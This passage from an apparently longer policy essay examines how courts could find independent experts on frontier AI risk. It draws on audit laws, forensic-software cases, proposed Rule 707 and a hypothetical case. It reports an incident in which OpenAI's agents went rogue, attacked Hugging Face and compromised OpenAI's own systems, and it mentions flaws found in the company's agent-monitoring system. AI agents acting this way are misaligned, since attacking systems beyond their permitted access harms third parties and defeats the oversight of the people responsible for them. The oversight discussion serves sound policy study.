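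Russell was a party expert. No court appears to have appointed a historian or a neutral expert to advise it on the dangers of frontier AI, partly because few cases have called for one. Yu and Hutson searched 559 federal opinions for disputes about certifying AI as safe and found none.

The closest precedent comes from competition law. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in online search, ordered a technical committee to help carry out his judgment. Its members had to have expertise in some combination of fields that included AI. They could not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before joining, and they could not go to work for one within a year of leaving. Helping to enforce a decision the judge has already made is easier than advising him on a disputed danger, but the committee's conflict-of-interest rules could be copied almost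 word for word.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI chose the outsiders who investigated its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)).

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in all, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. They received more than 1,000 very long transcripts and used AI models to get through them, but Wijk found that these models accepted the rogue agents' reasoning too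 readily. Cotra said the team learned some of the most important things on the last day, such as how the agents had organised themselves.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. It excludes earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. METR took no payment and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

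The investigators published details that embarrassed their host, so the invitation evidently did not silence them. The restricted scope is harder to excuse. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Like the historians whom tobacco companies asked only about newspapers, the team could answer its assigned question honestly and still leave readers with an incomplete picture. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent for the industry. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, replied that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also have secrets. Her comparison is good, but nuclear and aviation inspectors have legal powers, whereas METR had only OpenAI's permission.

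METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, and both were escorted and used OpenAI's devices. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page review, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently reveal what it had removed. The reviewers found several flaws, which OpenAI says it has fixed, but they had not checked the fixes.

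The same two organisations conducted both reviews in one summer. If a court wanted a neutral expert on OpenAI's safeguards, these researchers would probably be the best informed candidates. OpenAI's opponents could fairly object that the researchers had worked on the company's terms and might hope to be invited back. A rival developer might object too, because AI companies fear that evaluators who move between them will pass on secrets.

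METR has since proposed that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine the training data. METR could benefit from this proposal, since it would be an obvious candidate for the work. But the proposal would correct the main weakness of the July investigation if someone other than the developer also set the scope.

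### Public defenders and forensic software

Defence lawyers have had similar trouble finding experts on older software. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defenders' offices, which represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. The interviews covered programs that help the government convict people, such as facial recognition and software that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample.

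Several interviewees had struggled to find independent experts, since many people who understood the programs worked for the companies that sold them or for the government. A company wants police forces to believe in its product, and a government analyst may fear losing his job if he helps the defence. The few remaining experts were overworked. In one jurisdiction the court paid experts only at the end of the case, so lawyers had to find ones willing to wait for their money.

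Defenders also said that when a judge finally let them examine a program closely, the prosecutor or the company would sometimes withdraw the evidence, or the prosecutor would offer a better plea deal. This helped the client, but nobody learned whether the program was reliable, and the next defendant's lawyer had to start again. An AI company could avoid scrutiny in much the same way by settling a lawsuit shortly before the court's expert was due to report.

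Seventeen interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and defence lawyers have reasons to be suspicious of government laboratories. Some said they had no difficulty consulting their government laboratories. But American laboratories had used DNA software since at least 2011, and the makers of one program said that 80 per cent of certified laboratories had bought it, were testing it or already used it. More than a decade of use had not produced enough independent experts, so courts shouldn't expect the shortage in frontier AI to disappear as the technology becomes familiar. Hiring experts directly worked better. One interviewee said the difference between having in-house experts and not having them was "night and day", although most defenders' offices could not afford any.

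### Audit laws and the White House accord

Laws that require audits could enlarge the pool of independent experts, because people outside the companies would be paid to learn how frontier models work. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires. The agency would publish information about them and accept complaints of misconduct, and the bill would restrict their dealings with the companies they audit. A judge looking for an expert could start from the list of enrolled auditors, though enrolment would not show how much each auditor knew.

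Under SB 813, another California bill, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, after considering how independent they were of the industry. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries, which would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to seek the most lenient certifier. Bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their debt, and before 2008 those agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. A certifier would also struggle to be a neutral witness in a lawsuit over a model it had approved, because it would be defending its own judgment.

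Illinois SB 315 also relies on outside auditors. So does the accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so the auditor's independence depends on a company that can abandon the arrangement.

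Auditors' independence probably depends most on who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own auditors. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to say which mattered most. Random assignment also requires a list of competent auditors to draw from, and far fewer people can test a frontier model than can measure smoke.

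### Proposed Rule 707

When experts are scarce, lawyers may be tempted to submit an AI model's conclusions instead. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed rule on such evidence, Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Rule 702 already requires a human expert's testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on enough facts, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Rule 707 would impose the same requirements on machine output that a party offers without an expert, if an expert would normally give that kind of conclusion. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

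The proposal would not change the rules for a human expert who uses AI. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a witness in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help write his report. Because a person presents the opinion in such a case, Rule 702 applies and the other side's lawyers can question him. If a party offered only the AI-written analysis of the transcripts from METR's investigation, that analysis would have to satisfy Rule 707. If Wijk testified, lawyers could ask him how often the models had been wrong and how his team found out.

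Rule 707 might keep out some bad evidence, but it would not reduce the need for experts. A party would probably have to hire an expert to prove that its AI system was reliable. The proposal also does not cover a judge who asks a chatbot for a legislative fact about frontier AI, since no party has offered the answer as evidence.

### How courts could get better advice

The easiest improvement is a thorough disclosure form. It should ask about employment, shares, grants, consulting, free computing credits, public letters and any job the expert is discussing with a potential employer. The expert should have to update it until the case ends, because one member of the breast-implant panel acquired ties to a defendant after his appointment. Nearly everyone will have something to declare, so the judge will still have to decide which disclosures matter. Shares in a party or its competitor should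 disqualify a candidate. The judge could leave a grant from a foundation with no direct stake, or a signature on a letter, for cross-examination.

A judge can also appoint two experts from opposing camps, such as a scientist who wants frontier models licensed and one who thinks the danger is overstated. Each has a strong incentive to find the other's mistakes. This works best when both can see the evidence. If neither has had access to an unreleased model, they may agree on something false about it. The choice of camps can also leave people out. Khlaaf complains that AI companies ignore established safety practice from other industries, a point that two experts arguing about extinction might never raise.

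Australian courts often question opposing experts together. The experts meet without the lawyers, write down where they agree and disagree, and then give evidence side by side, with the judge leading the discussion. The Federation of American Scientists suggested a similar meeting for the scientists with security clearances in the hydrogen-bomb case. Joint questioning quickly reveals disagreements that are only about words, but a confident speaker can dominate a more careful one, so the experts should write their separate reports first.

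If the dispute involves a historical analogy, the panel should include a historian as well as an engineer. The engineer can say how closely a test of a model resembles a pressure test on a boiler, and the historian can correct the engineer's account of what the boiler inspectors did. The judge or the legislature would still decide whether the analogy is good enough. A legislature could also ask laymen to weigh the evidence, as Cambridge did with its review board.

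Foreign experts may be further removed from American politics, but they deal with the same few companies and often have even less access. Former employees know more about how a company works, but many still hold shares, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Barring them from serving until a year after they leave makes them more independent of their old employer, but it also means their inside knowledge is at least a year old. Some have also become campaigners. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, told reporters after the Hugging Face attack that there was "no oversight, no requirements, no licensing". He might be an excellent expert for one of the parties, but a court could hardly appoint him as a neutral expert.

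Public institutes are the best long-term answer because they can pay steady salaries and a legislature can give them a right to inspect models. They are not automatically neutral, however. Some defenders interviewed by Jin and Salehi said that government laboratories sided with prosecutors and told prosecutors about the defence's requests. In a challenge to a state's AI law, scientists at a state institute would work for the defendant, the state itself. Federal scientists could be working for the plaintiff, because the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026, on President Trump's orders, to sue states over their AI laws. An institute that served courts would therefore need a fixed budget and a board that no litigant could dismiss.

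### Choosing an expert in a hypothetical case

Suppose a state requires developers to have each new frontier model tested to see whether it could attack power grids and hospitals. If the testers find that it could, the developer must delay the release for 60 days while engineers repair the flaws that the model could exploit. A developer sues in federal court and argues that the law restricts speech. The state compares its law to the pressure tests in the 1852 steamboat Act, and the developer compares it to the encryption licences of the 1990s. The judge decides that intermediate scrutiny applies, so she has to know whether the tests work and whether the delay burdens speech much more than necessary.

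1. She separates the questions. An AI expert will report how well the tests detect the ability and how long they take. A historian will report what the boiler inspectors and the encryption licensing officials actually did, and whether people obeyed. She keeps for herself the question of how close an analogy has to be.
2. She asks both sides for names and has every candidate complete the disclosure form. Of 40 AI candidates, 22 work for frontier developers or hold shares in them, six have grants or contracts from one, five advised the legislature on the bill, and four decline. Three remain.
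3. She appoints one of them, a university researcher who has tested only released models. To make up for this, she orders the developer to let the researcher run the new model and see the company's test results under a confidentiality order.
4. The researcher meets the two party experts without the lawyers, and they write a joint memorandum. The historian answers the same questions about steamboats and encryption, and the researcher comments on the historian's draft.
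5. Lawyers for both sides question the researcher and the historian under oath.

With the order in step 3, a federal judge can compel a party to disclose relevant evidence, which METR could not do. A developer that brought the lawsuit would find it awkward to refuse. The judge has less power over companies outside the case. She could enforce a subpoena for their test results, but they would probably resist, so her expert might know one company's models well and other companies' models only from public documents.

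This procedure would also take too long for the judge's first ruling. The developer would ask for a temporary order to stop the law before it took effect, and the judge might have only a few weeks to decide. She would have to rule on written statements, as Judge Warren did in 1979, and reconsider after the expert reported. The expert's report should also name the models tested and the date, because an appeals court might read it a year later.

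Suppose the researcher finds that the tests flag nine in ten models that have the dangerous ability, but also one in five harmless models. If ten models out of 100 are dangerous, the tests will flag nine of them and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The law would delay 27 models, two-thirds of them harmless. The parties' experts might dispute the false-alarm rate or the assumption that one model in ten is dangerous, and the court's expert could help the judge choose between their figures. The judge has to decide herself whether a state may delay two harmless models for every dangerous one, because that is a legal question.
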